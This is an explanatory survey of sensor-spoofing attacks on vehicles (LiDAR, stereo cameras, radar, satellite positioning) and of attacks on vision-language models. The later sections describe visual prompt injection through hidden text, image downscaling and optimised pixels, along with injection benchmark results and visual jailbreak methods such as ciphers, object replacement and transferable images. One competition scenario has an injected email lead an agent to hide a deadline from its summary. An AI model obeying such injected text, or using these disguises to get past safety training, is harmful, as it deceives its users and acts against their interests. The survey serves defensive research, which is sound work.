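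In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) use the full waveform to find the true echo, which is weaker than the attack pulses. Many modern LiDARs measure several directions at once, and the attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so every receiver records the same attack pulses at the same time. The true echoes arrive at different times because each laser beam hits a different surface.

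An engineer could try to isolate the true echoes by subtracting the average of the simultaneous waveforms from each one. In simulations, this recovered at most 45% of the points to within half a metre, because some attack pulses remained and the subtraction weakened the true echoes. A neural network trained to mark the attack pulses recovered 83% to 90% of the points when the LiDAR measured at least four directions at once. With no defence, about 3% of the points were right.

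Yoshida and colleagues then tried the network on a real LiDAR, built with a manufacturer to output its waveforms. The network recovered 92% of the vehicles that flooding had hidden in stationary scenes, and 73% in scenes recorded while driving at up to 30.5 km/h. This is impressive for a network trained only on simulated attacks. However, the real tests used ordinary flooding, not an attack designed to defeat the network, and several defences for images looked just as good until someone designed such an attack against them. Most LiDARs already in use also don't output the waveform, so operators can't add this defence to them.

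### Deceiving LiDAR with mirrors

Timing randomisation and fingerprinting don't help against a mirror, because the pulses that come back are the LiDAR's own. A pulse can bounce off the mirror, hit a wall and return by the same path. The LiDAR calculates positions as if each pulse travelled in a straight line, so it places the wall behind the mirror. If the mirror is 6 metres away and the wall is 4 metres from the mirror, a phantom wall appears 10 metres away in the direction of the mirror.

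In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirror tiles costing about $60 to make the self-driving software Autoware detect a car that wasn't there. Its detector reported the phantom car with 65% confidence when they used four tiles and 74% when they used six. When driving at 8 km/h, Autoware stopped for the phantom. The angle of the mirrors determined whether the phantom appeared well before the vehicle turned or suddenly in the middle of the turn.

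A mirror can also hide an object by reflecting the pulses away from it. The researchers put one in front of a traffic cone 4 metres from a stationary vehicle, and the cone disappeared from the point cloud at every angle they tried. Some of the reflected pulses hit the ground, so the vehicle's map showed clear road where the cone and mirror stood, with no gap that might have raised suspicion.

The researchers could expose both tricks with a thermal camera. The mirror looked colder than the road, and the camera showed no heat where LiDAR had reported a car. These differences can disappear in hot weather, and thermal cameras usually have too little resolution to pick out a small or distant mirror.

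### How detectors respond to false point clouds

The effect of a false point cloud depends partly on the detector. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) simulated injection and removal attacks in recorded drives and tested nine detectors. CenterPoint, which had the lowest score on unaltered data, reported a vehicle for 32% of the densest phantoms that stayed fixed to the road. PTT, which had the highest score, did so for 50%. CenterPoint did worse in the removal test with the widest target area, where about 90% of the points disappeared. It missed 77% of the hidden vehicles, while PTT missed 50%. A good detector can therefore make use of a few surviving points, but when the attack removed every point in the target area, all nine detectors missed at least 94% of the vehicles.

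The explanation may lie in how developers train detectors. Developers often create extra training examples by copying vehicles from one recording into another, but they do not always remove the points that the added vehicle would block from view. The result looks much like an injection attack, so a detector that has learned well from such data may accept phantoms more readily. Zhang and colleagues' evidence for this is indirect. When they gave one detector a memory of earlier measurements, it resisted removal slightly better in every setting but resisted injection slightly worse in five of the six.

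Combining several scans gives limited protection, because detectors rely mostly on the latest one. In one object-removal test, a detector that combines four scans missed about 47% of the targets when only the latest scan was false, and about 90% when all four were. When the latest scan was clean and the other three were false, it missed only about 15%. A brief attack can therefore work, but its effect fades quickly. Zhang and colleagues didn't check these results with real lasers.

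### Making a vehicle lose its position

Many vehicles also use LiDAR to work out where they are. Software for simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) compares each scan with earlier ones and looks for the movement that best explains the difference. In a simple version, it chooses the rotation R and shift t that minimise

the sum of ‖Rpᵢ + t − qᵢ‖² over all matched points,

where pᵢ is a point in the new scan and qᵢ is its match in an earlier one. False points enter the same sum. Suppose the vehicle is standing still, and a fifth of the matched points belong to a false wall that comes 1 metre nearer between two scans. If the software looks only for a shift, the best fit is one fifth of a metre, so the vehicle appears to have moved 20 cm. At ten scans a second, this adds up to 2 metres every second.

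SLAM software ignores matches between points that are too far apart. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a false wall keeps changing its distance in steps just small enough to pass this test. The wall's shape also makes the false points pull the estimated position in the same direction. In simulations with three SLAM programs, the attack caused a position error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a false wall that stayed at the same distance. On an ordinary road, an error of 29 cm may be enough to take a car out of its lane.

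Nagata and colleagues measured an attack success rate of nearly 100% in an indoor test with a VLP-16 LiDAR. They processed each recording 100 times with different random starting values, so the rate doesn't represent 100 separate attacks. The attacker also has to know the scan pattern, and the researchers expect the attack to have less effect on newer LiDARs.

Their defence compares the LiDAR's estimates of the vehicle's movement with those from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation from inside the vehicle and which the laser cannot affect. If the two differ too much in direction or speed, the vehicle ignores the LiDAR position, relies on the inertial sensors and restarts SLAM when the attack ends. In simulations, the check caught 97% of the spoofing, and 96% of its alarms were correct.

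Inertial sensors can replace LiDAR only for a short time because their errors build up. An uncorrected acceleration error of a gives a position error of ½at² after time t. With an error of 0.05 m/s², the vehicle's estimated position would be off by 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 90 metres after a minute. Counting wheel turns slows this drift, but an attacker may still be able to keep spoofing the LiDAR until the estimate is too inaccurate to use.

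### Stripes and stereo cameras

A stereo camera emits no signal, so an attacker has no echo to imitate. The shift of an object between its two views, called the disparity, is larger for nearby objects:

distance = focal length × baseline ÷ disparity.

The baseline is the distance between the lenses. With a baseline of 0.2 metres and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a disparity of 10 pixels means the object is 20 metres away, and a disparity of 20 pixels means it is 10 metres away.

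To find the disparity, the software has to recognise the same spot in both images. Repeated patterns make this difficult because one stripe looks like the next. If the stripes on an object 20 metres away repeat every 10 pixels and the correct disparity is 10 pixels, disparities of 20 and 30 pixels also fit well. Matching the wrong stripe could therefore make the object appear to be 10 or 6.7 metres away.

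*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a September press release from the University of Florida, describes how researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. Another vehicle's perception system judged part of it to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger braking. Other patterns could make an obstacle seem further away. Conventional algorithms and AI models had the same weakness, and an ordinary fence can cause the error without an attacker. The release gives no success rates, so it's hard to tell how often this would happen on a road.

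*DepthVanish* (Xing and eight co-authors, 2025) tested a simple repeated pattern on a small patch 7 metres away. The pattern failed to fool the software, which estimated the distance at 7.1 metres, probably because the surroundings helped it find the right match. After the researchers optimised the spacing between the repeated elements, their patches fooled two leading stereo models and a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense.

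Attackers can also try to make an obstacle blend into the background, which is more dangerous than making it seem too close. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a texture that covers an object's whole surface and makes the object appear as far away as the background. In tests with a complete perception system, the vehicle missed obstacles and planned faulty paths.

It can be hard to measure how well such attacks work. For *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), researchers drove a ground vehicle towards printed patches and recorded about 144 image pairs per test. The vehicle had no LiDAR, so they had to compare the software's output with estimated depths instead of measured ones.

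The Florida researchers tried to fix the matching process. They changed conventional software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing the wrong match, and modified AI models to respond differently to such patterns. This seems more promising than training on a long list of dangerous patterns, because an attacker can always design another.

### Radar

Most car radars send out a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing wave has moved on to a higher frequency, and the difference between the two reveals the delay. If the frequency rises by S hertz per second, an object at distance d produces a difference of

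S × 2d/c.

If the transmitted frequency rises by 10 megahertz per microsecond, the echo from an object 20 metres away differs from the outgoing signal by about 1.33 megahertz, and the echo from an object 10 metres away differs by half that.

An attacker can therefore create a phantom object by sending back a copy of the wave with a false delay, or with a frequency shift that mimics a delay. The attacker also has an advantage in signal strength. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance because the wave spreads out on the way to the object and again on the way back. The attacker's signal travels only one way, so it weakens with the square. At twice the distance, the echo falls to a sixteenth of its strength and the attacker's signal only to a quarter. Sato and colleagues cite a low-cost distance-spoofing attack on this type of radar, which Miura and colleagues published in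 2019.

The phantom's measured speed must also match its change in distance. Radar measures relative speed from small changes in the echo between one wave and the next, so a phantom that comes 10 metres nearer every second but shows a speed of zero is easy to reject. Randomly varying the timing and slope of the waves makes them harder to copy, as random variation does for LiDAR pulses. An attacker who only wants to hide an object can transmit noise to drown out its echo, but the radar can usually detect the added noise.

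### Satellite positioning and signal authentication

A satellite receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from satellites whose positions it knows. For satellite i, the measured distance is

ρᵢ = ‖x − sᵢ‖ + c × b,

where x is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the satellite's position and b is the error of the receiver's clock. The position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. If one signal arrives 100 nanoseconds late, that satellite seems 30 metres further away.

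Navigation satellites are about 20,000 km up, and their signals are so weak on the ground that a small transmitter nearby can overpower them. A spoofer imitates the signals of several satellites, with delays that fit a false position. The attacker can first match the real signals and then shift the delays gradually, so that the reported position doesn't jump. Because the false signals are consistent with one another, comparing them doesn't expose the attack. A delivery vehicle could be a street away from where its receiver places it. Ships and aircraft have already encountered such false signals.

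Authentication makes satellite navigation signals harder to imitate. Galileo, the European satellite system, lets civilian receivers check cryptographically that a navigation message comes from the system. It publishes each key shortly after using it, so a receiver also needs a roughly correct time from another source to avoid accepting a message forged after the key became public. Military GPS signals go further by encrypting the code that receivers use to measure arrival time, so an attacker without the key can't generate the signal.

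Neither method proves that a signal came straight from the satellite. An attacker can record genuine signals in one place and rebroadcast them in another, with every signature intact. The receiver then calculates the position of the recording antenna, and the extra delay appears as an error in the receiver's clock. LiDAR fingerprinting has the same limit, because an echo that has bounced off a mirror still carries the right fingerprint.

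A receiver can detect a rebroadcast with an accurate clock, which would reveal the extra delay, or with several antennas, which would show that all the signals come from one direction. It can also check its position against the vehicle's inertial sensors, as in the defence against D-SLAMSpoof. If an attacker jams the satellite signals with noise, authentication doesn't help because the receiver has no signals to verify, and the vehicle has to navigate with other sensors.

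## How can an image carry instructions to a language model?

An image can contain words, and a language model that reads them may act on them. Suppose someone tapes a note to a garden gate asking drivers to leave all parcels at number 12. A delivery vehicle's vision-language model reads the note through the same camera it uses to read house numbers, and it may change the destination even though the customer never asked for the change.

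Putting instructions in an image is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in material that a model processes and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The user is usually the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells an AI agent to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. Asking the agent to summarise the inbox may set off the theft, and the attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

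### One stream for instructions and content

A language model's input sequence usually begins with the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's request and then whatever the model fetches, such as web pages, emails and pictures. Developers insert special tokens to mark who supplied each part and train the model to prioritize the developer and the user. But these markers are only more vectors in the same sequence, so whether the model treats the parts differently depends on its training.

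Database software solved a similar problem by accepting commands and data separately. If a customer types a command into the surname field, the database stores it as a surname instead of running it. A transformer receives commands and data through the same channel.

Developers can't just train a model to ignore every instruction in the content it reads, because users want it to follow some of them. For example, a delivery vehicle should probably obey a sign that says "Please use the side entrance", even though a stranger wrote it. The model has to infer from the context whether its user would want it to follow an instruction, and an attacker can write part of that context.

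### Visible words, hidden words and pixel patterns

The simplest visual injection is readable text on a sign, in a photograph or in an advertisement on a web page. The attacker does not need to know the model's parameters, and the text can work on any model that reads well. A person could notice it, but few people check every picture that an agent processes.

An attacker can also hide the text from people. Letters that differ from their background by a few grey levels are hard to see, but an image encoder receives the exact pixel values and may pick up the difference. Another method exploits the software that often shrinks large images before they reach a model. If the software reduces a photograph from 4,000 × 3,000 pixels to 1,000 × 750 by keeping one pixel in sixteen, an attacker can set those pixels so that text appears only in the smaller version. Software that averages neighbouring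 pixels makes this harder, and showing the user the reduced image would expose the text.

The third kind of injection contains no text at all. The attacker calculates a small change d to an image x, as for the adversarial examples that fool classifiers, but the target is now a whole sentence instead of a label. If q is the user's question and the desired output consists of the tokens t₁ to tₘ, the attacker looks for the change that will

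minimise −Σ ln P(tₖ | x + d, q, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ e.

The sum runs over all m tokens. The attacker usually doesn't know what the user will ask, so the computer averages this loss over many possible questions. The model also has to produce every token correctly. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 95%, the model produces the whole sentence only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and at 99% it does so 82% of the time. The calculation needs the gradients of the target model or a similar one, so most attackers would find readable words easier to use.

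A filter that scans text misses all three kinds because an image file contains pixel values, not characters. An operator can first run software that converts pictures of text into characters, then scan the result. This catches a clearly printed sign but may miss faint, distorted or handwritten words that the model can still read. It also misses text that appears only after resizing if the filter gets the full-size image, and it can't detect a pixel pattern that contains no words.

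### Agents that work from screenshots

Some agents operate a computer as a person does. The software takes a screenshot, the model chooses a mouse click or some typing, the software carries it out, and the cycle repeats. Every advertisement, chat message and document on the screen therefore becomes input to the model. A web page's code records which part came from the site and which from an advertiser, but a screenshot merges them into one picture. An attacker who influences the agent can also do a lot of damage, because browser agents can, as Anthropic points out, open web addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

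In February 2026, Anthropic published unusually detailed figures on this risk in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6. A system card reports a developer's tests of a new model. According to VentureBeat, attacks on the model in a graphical interface without additional safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts.

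If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 78.6% by the eighth attempt (1 − 0.822⁸ = 79%), and the chance of 200 failures in a row would be about 1 in 10¹⁷. The scenarios must therefore differ in difficulty. Later Anthropic cards use 14 scenarios for this test, and 78.6% is 11/14, so the attacker probably succeeded at least once in eleven scenarios and never in the other three. If so, attacks in the eleven succeeded about 23% of the time on average. Attacks in the other three probably had less than a 1.5% chance per attempt, because a 1.5% chance would produce at least one success in 200 independent attempts about 95% of the time.

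An older Claude model had shown the same pattern in a different test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Extra attempts help an attacker most in scenarios that are already easy.

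### Falling rates and a stronger attacker

Anthropic's later models did much better in the graphical interface. The table combines the February figures with those in Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and its September card for Claude Fable 5.1. All the models could reason in writing before acting, which developers call thinking. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario.

| Model and date of card | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, with safeguards |
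|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | 17.8% | 11 of 14 (inferred) | 8 of 14 (inferred) |
| Opus 4.8, July | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Opus 5, July | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, September retest | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1, September | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

The averages again don't show how much success rates differed between scenarios. In July, all of the roughly 15 successful attempts against Opus 5 came in one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. Safeguards lowered the share of successful attempts against Opus 4.8 from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose by one, presumably by chance.

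The September card also corrects an error. Gray Swan, the security company whose automated attacker Anthropic uses for these tests, found that runs of the Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" had used thinking. The July card gave Opus 5 a rate of 0.39% without thinking. The corrected rate is 3.57%, and attacks succeeded in four scenarios instead of one. Thinking therefore seems to protect Opus 5 when it works from screenshots. It didn't protect Opus 4.8, which did slightly worse with thinking than without.

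The measured success rate also depends on how good the attacker is. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of its attacker for coding tasks, where the injected instructions arrive as text. Against Opus 5 with thinking, the old version had succeeded in 2.68% of attempts, while the new one succeeded in 90.93%, and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used to measure it, and real attackers rarely know their target so well. Still, the card reports no such upgrade for the screenshot test, so the 0.07% rate for Fable 5.1 may reflect the older attacker's limits as much as the model's robustness.

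Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, followed in November by Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), simply calls it more resistant.

### What 272,000 human attempts found

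People find attacks that automated tools miss. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, gave no sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text injected into a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, so the user has no reason to look further.

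Participants could see the conversation before the attack and knew which action they had to trigger, while a real attacker would usually have to guess both. But each attack had only one turn, so participants couldn't respond to what the agent did. Most of the models also ran without extended thinking. Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

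A success rate of 0.5% can still matter when attacks are easy to repeat. At that rate, an attacker whose text reaches agents a thousand times can expect about five successes. Successful attacks in the competition also kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate, so participants didn't run out of ideas. Even Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all of them.

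Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5, the best-protected model, were also the most likely to work on other models. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the 44 selected attacks that had succeeded against that model, between 44% and 81% succeeded on each of the others. None of the selected attacks on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which presented the situation as a simulation with its own controls, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The models come from different companies, so the weakness probably lies in how developers teach models to follow instructions generally.

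### Are images more dangerous than text?

In the competition, attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts against agents that used software tools through text, 3.13% against agents that worked from screenshots, and 2.51% against coding agents. Some models, however, were more vulnerable when they worked from screenshots. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 1.1% of the time with screenshots and 0.6% with text-based tools. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 16.2% and 8.9%.

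Gray Swan now tests newer models with attacks that succeeded in its competitions. In the September card, the chance that an attacker would succeed against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts was 4.1% with screenshots, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with text-based tools. The model was very resistant overall, but least so with screenshots. These results don't show that images are inherently more dangerous, because the three settings use different tasks and attacks. A fair comparison would give the same model the same instruction once as text and once as an image, and neither the competition nor these cards did that.

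The same benchmark allows a rough comparison between companies, although its overall rates mix screenshots with text. In July, the chance that an attack succeeded within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's model. By September, Gray Swan had more attacks and scenarios, and Opus 5's rate rose to 4.8%. Fable 5.1's rate was 1.0%. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate of the models not made by Anthropic, at 9.2%, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published these comparisons, and the other companies' models may have run with or without additional safeguards.

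The companies' own documents make comparison harder. VentureBeat compared those from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic tested four kinds of environment. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks through connectors, which link a model to other services, and Google published no injection figures for Gemini 3. The OpenAI and Google documents therefore did not show how well their models resisted instructions in images.

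### Signs in the physical world

If a model has a camera, an attacker can give it instructions without access to a web page. In the physical prompt injection attack (PPIA), researchers put written instructions on objects in a vision-language model's view. They didn't need access to the model or knowledge of the user's question. The reported success rates in simulation ranged from 70% to 98%. Lettering is usually clearer in simulation than through a real camera, so a muddy lens or a sharp angle could lower these rates.

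CHAI (command hijacking against embodied AI) automatically searches for the wording that best changes a machine's decision. It tests misleading signs on models that choose landing sites for drones, drive cars and track objects from the air, and on a small real vehicle.

Written signs avoid much of the difficulty of adversarial patches because people designed letters to stay legible as distance, angle and light change. A sign that fools one model may also fool another because both can read text.

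Instructions in an image can affect smart glasses as well as vehicles. If the glasses send what the wearer sees to an assistant, a poster across the street becomes part of the assistant's input. The risk depends on what the assistant can do. An assistant that only describes the scene might describe it wrongly, but one with access to the wearer's messages might send a message.

### Training and classifiers

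Developers train models to ignore injected instructions by showing them examples. The drop from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 suggests that better training can help a great deal. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports progress in a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. But resistance in one setting doesn't guarantee resistance in another. In the July card, Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards followed injected instructions in 0.82% of attempts in the graphical interface and 29.7% in the browser test.

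Anthropic uses classifiers outside the main model, called probes, to inspect what an agent receives and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction before the agent acts. The probes seem to work unevenly on screenshots. With thinking on, they cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 by about 70% in coding but only 28% in the graphical interface. For Claude Sonnet 5 without thinking, the September card reports the reverse, with successful attacks falling by 79% in the graphical interface and 7% against the stronger coding attacker.

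The classifier's quality also matters. In a browser test of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

A second classifier can check what the agent is about to do. Anthropic's "auto mode" combines the probes with such a classifier, which blocks potentially dangerous actions. If each layer independently missed 10% of attacks, only 1% would get past both. But an attacker can look for wording that evades both layers, so real failures may not be independent.

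In the July browser test, which delivered some attacks in screenshots and others as page text, auto mode cut attackers' success rate against Opus 5 from 3.70% to zero across 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called this a big deal. The result is good, but with a sample of 129, attackers could still be able to break up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios, at 95% confidence. Anthropic explained in September that it had developed the browser attacks against the older Opus 4.7 and then used them on newer models, so the test doesn't show what an attacker could do by adapting to auto mode.

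A safeguard against one kind of misuse can also make a product easier to attack in another way. Anthropic's classifier for dangerous cybersecurity requests passes the requests it flags from Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8. In the test with the original coding attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Injected instructions succeeded in 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 answered, but in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

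### Permissions and confirmation

An operator can also limit what a successful injection achieves. Anthropic considers agents exposed when they can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. If an agent can summarise emails but not send them, an injection could still make it give a false summary, but couldn't make it forward the messages. This restriction makes the agent less useful, since many people want it to answer the emails too.

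Asking the user to confirm risky actions keeps the agent's abilities but adds a human check. The user needs to see the real action, such as the address that will receive a file, because an agent following injected instructions may describe its action misleadingly. Someone who has approved fifty harmless clicks in a morning is unlikely to examine the next one carefully, so an operator should probably require confirmation only for payments, deletions and messages to strangers. A delivery vehicle may have nobody on board to ask, but it could check a change of address with the customer by phone.

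### Can developers eliminate prompt injection?

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. The main argument for this view is that a useful agent has to let outside content influence its actions. An agent asked to book the cheapest flight, for example, has to choose which button to click based on the prices on the page. If it ignored the page, it couldn't be attacked through it, but it also couldn't do the task. As long as the model itself classifies influences as legitimate or not, an attacker can look for wording that it misclassifies. The jump from 2.68% to 90.93% against Opus 5 shows how much a better search can help the attacker.

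The opposing argument is that a system can enforce a boundary even if its model can't. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that keep untrusted content away from the part of a system that decides what to do next. For example, the delivery vehicle could fix its destination from the customer's request before it looks at the street. A separate model would then read the signs and could return only "entrance open", "entrance closed" or "unclear". A note telling the vehicle to go to number 12 would have no effect, however persuasive, because ordinary software would reject any address from the model that read it.

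Such a design can completely rule out particular consequences, which training has not done. But the system can still be misled by false information. A false cardboard sign reading "Entrance closed" contains no instruction, yet the vehicle may still drive away without delivering the parcel.

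## Does safety training in text carry over to images?

A user who wants help with something a model's developer forbids can type the request or put it in a picture. Putting it in a picture is called a visual jailbreak, and it may work if the model has learned to refuse certain words but not the same request in other forms.

### Why refusals might not carry over

Developers usually build a vision-language model by taking a language model that already refuses harmful requests and training it to use images. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) traces the resulting weakness in safety on images to what Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalisation, in which a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training didn't cover. For example, a model may learn to read text in images from many pictures of signs and documents, very few of which call for a refusal.

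Harmless text can also become a harmful request when paired with an image, as when someone asks "How do I switch this on?" about a picture of a bomb rather than a bread maker. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) examined such cases and found that explicit harmful text is crucial to triggering a model's internal safety signal.

A fairly direct test is to present the same kind of request with the harmful part either in the text or in the image. In *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026), researchers did this with three reasoning models, giving them a written safety reminder and 100 test requests. Moving the harmful part to the image raised the attack success rate from 0.0% to 51.5% on LLaVA-CoT, from 25.3% to 39.2% on R1-OneVision and from 2.0% to 21.0% on MiMo-VL-7B-RL.

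Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, kept the harmful instruction identical and changed the image. On most of their five models, the instruction rarely succeeded on its own or with an unrelated harmless picture, but images designed for an attack raised the success rate substantially. The mere presence of a picture therefore doesn't explain why such attacks work. On one model, the success rates of two versions of the same attack with different padding and borders differed by 19 percentage points, so a published rate may depend heavily on how the researchers drew the images.

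### Four ways to disguise a request

In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of using images to disguise forbidden requests. They tested six models, using up to 159 requests from a standard set. The visual cipher replaces words with symbols and supplies a key. Object replacement swaps a dangerous object in a scene for a harmless one, so that only the surroundings suggest the original. Text replacement does the same with words on things like book covers. Visual riddles make the model infer a forbidden idea from a series of harmless pictures.

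Each disguise has a text counterpart, and the two replacement attacks share one. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded at least once in five attempts or, for riddles, with at least one combination of riddles.

| Model | Cipher: text / image | Object replacement: text / image | Text replacement: text / image | Riddle: text / image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 / 40.9 | 8.1 / 4.1 | 8.1 / 12.9 | 39.6 / 13.8 |
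| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 / 97.5 | 58.8 / 52.0 | 58.8 / 32.8 | 67.9 / 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 / 14.5 | 19.0 / 45.6 | 19.0 / 48.6 | – / 6.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 / 8.2 | 16.9 / 11.5 | 16.9 / 14.4 | 24.5 / 13.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 / 86.2 | 29.5 / 35.6 | 29.5 / 51.5 | 51.6 / 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 / 87.4 | 39.0 / 41.1 | 39.0 / 58.1 | 62.3 / 38.4 |

In the study's main comparison, the cipher succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 for 40.9% of requests as an image and 10.7% as text. On a single attempt, the rates were 15.1% and 4.4%. Both versions encode the same requests word by word, add unused entries to the key and include an instruction to decode the message before acting on it. The comparison therefore controls for the request, the use of a code and the prompting strategy.

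The comparison between the text and visual ciphers doesn't control for how hard each is to decode. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 95.2% of attempts with the text cipher and misunderstood 0.6%, while with the visual cipher it refused 45.8% and misunderstood 37.2%. A text cipher as hard to decode as the visual one might also have got past some refusals. The gap also varied by topic. Of the 48 additional requests that succeeded as images, 22 concerned cybercrime and none concerned misinformation.

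In the table, the image version of the attack worked better in 11 of 23 comparisons and the text version in 12. Riddles always worked better as text, largely because models misunderstood the picture versions more often. The results support a safety gap between text and images for particular models and disguises, but not a general rule that images are more dangerous. As models get better at interpreting pictures, some attacks that now fail because the model misunderstands the image could succeed.

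### What happens inside the model

Earlier research found that a language model's tendency to refuse corresponds to roughly one direction among its internal vectors. Let h be the vector at a given layer after the model has read a prompt. The refusal direction is

r = average h for harmful prompts − average h for harmless prompts,

and the cosine of the angle between r and a new prompt's h shows how strongly that prompt activates the refusal signal.

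Azulay and colleagues found that in the later layers of Qwen3-VL-32B, undisguised harmful text produced the strongest signal, harmful images a moderate one, and the replacement attacks a much weaker one. The difference between undisguised text and undisguised images is consistent with a gap between modalities. But the signal was also weak for replacement attacks in text, so disguise can weaken it without an image.

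They also estimated which words the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B favoured at each layer. After they replaced a dangerous object in an image, words such as "bomb" could still score highly in the middle and later layers. The model may therefore infer the danger from the surroundings without activating its refusal signal strongly enough. The analysis is preliminary and covers only Qwen models, so it can't explain the result for Claude.

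### Do optimised images work on closed models?

The four disguises don't require access to a model's parameters. An attacker can instead optimise an image's pixels on an open model and try the result on a closed one. This often works against image classifiers, but early attempts on vision-language models mostly failed.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models. Their jailbreak images always worked on the models they were optimised against but had little or no effect on others, even when optimised against eight models at once. The images transferred only between very similar models. For example, an image made for one model raised a score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on closely related models trained on more data, compared with about 87.5%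 on the original model. The researchers did not claim that wider transfer was impossible.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, argue that earlier jailbreak images were fitted too closely to one model because the optimisation required an exact sequence of words. Their method, UltraBreak, rewards answers similar in meaning to the target text and keeps only patterns that survive rotation, resizing and smoothing. The resulting images contain shapes resembling letters, which many models have learned to recognise.

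Attacks using a single UltraBreak image succeeded an average of 32.26% of the time on three small closed models, compared with 20.00% for the same requests without an attack. This test excluded the most harmful requests. The attack also adds written instructions, and on the open model LLaVA-1.6, the text alone raised success on one test set from 21% to 91%. The image may therefore account for only part of the 12-point gain on closed models.

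Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, report higher attack success rates on larger closed models, with 41.94% on GPT-5.6 and 47.05% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Simply writing the request in an image achieved 17.25% and 19.71%. Their method searches along a continuous path of images that all jailbreak an open model. Two small classifiers, trained on the closed model's past responses, predict whether it will answer and whether the answer will be harmful. The attacker needs examples of the closed model's behaviour but not its parameters.

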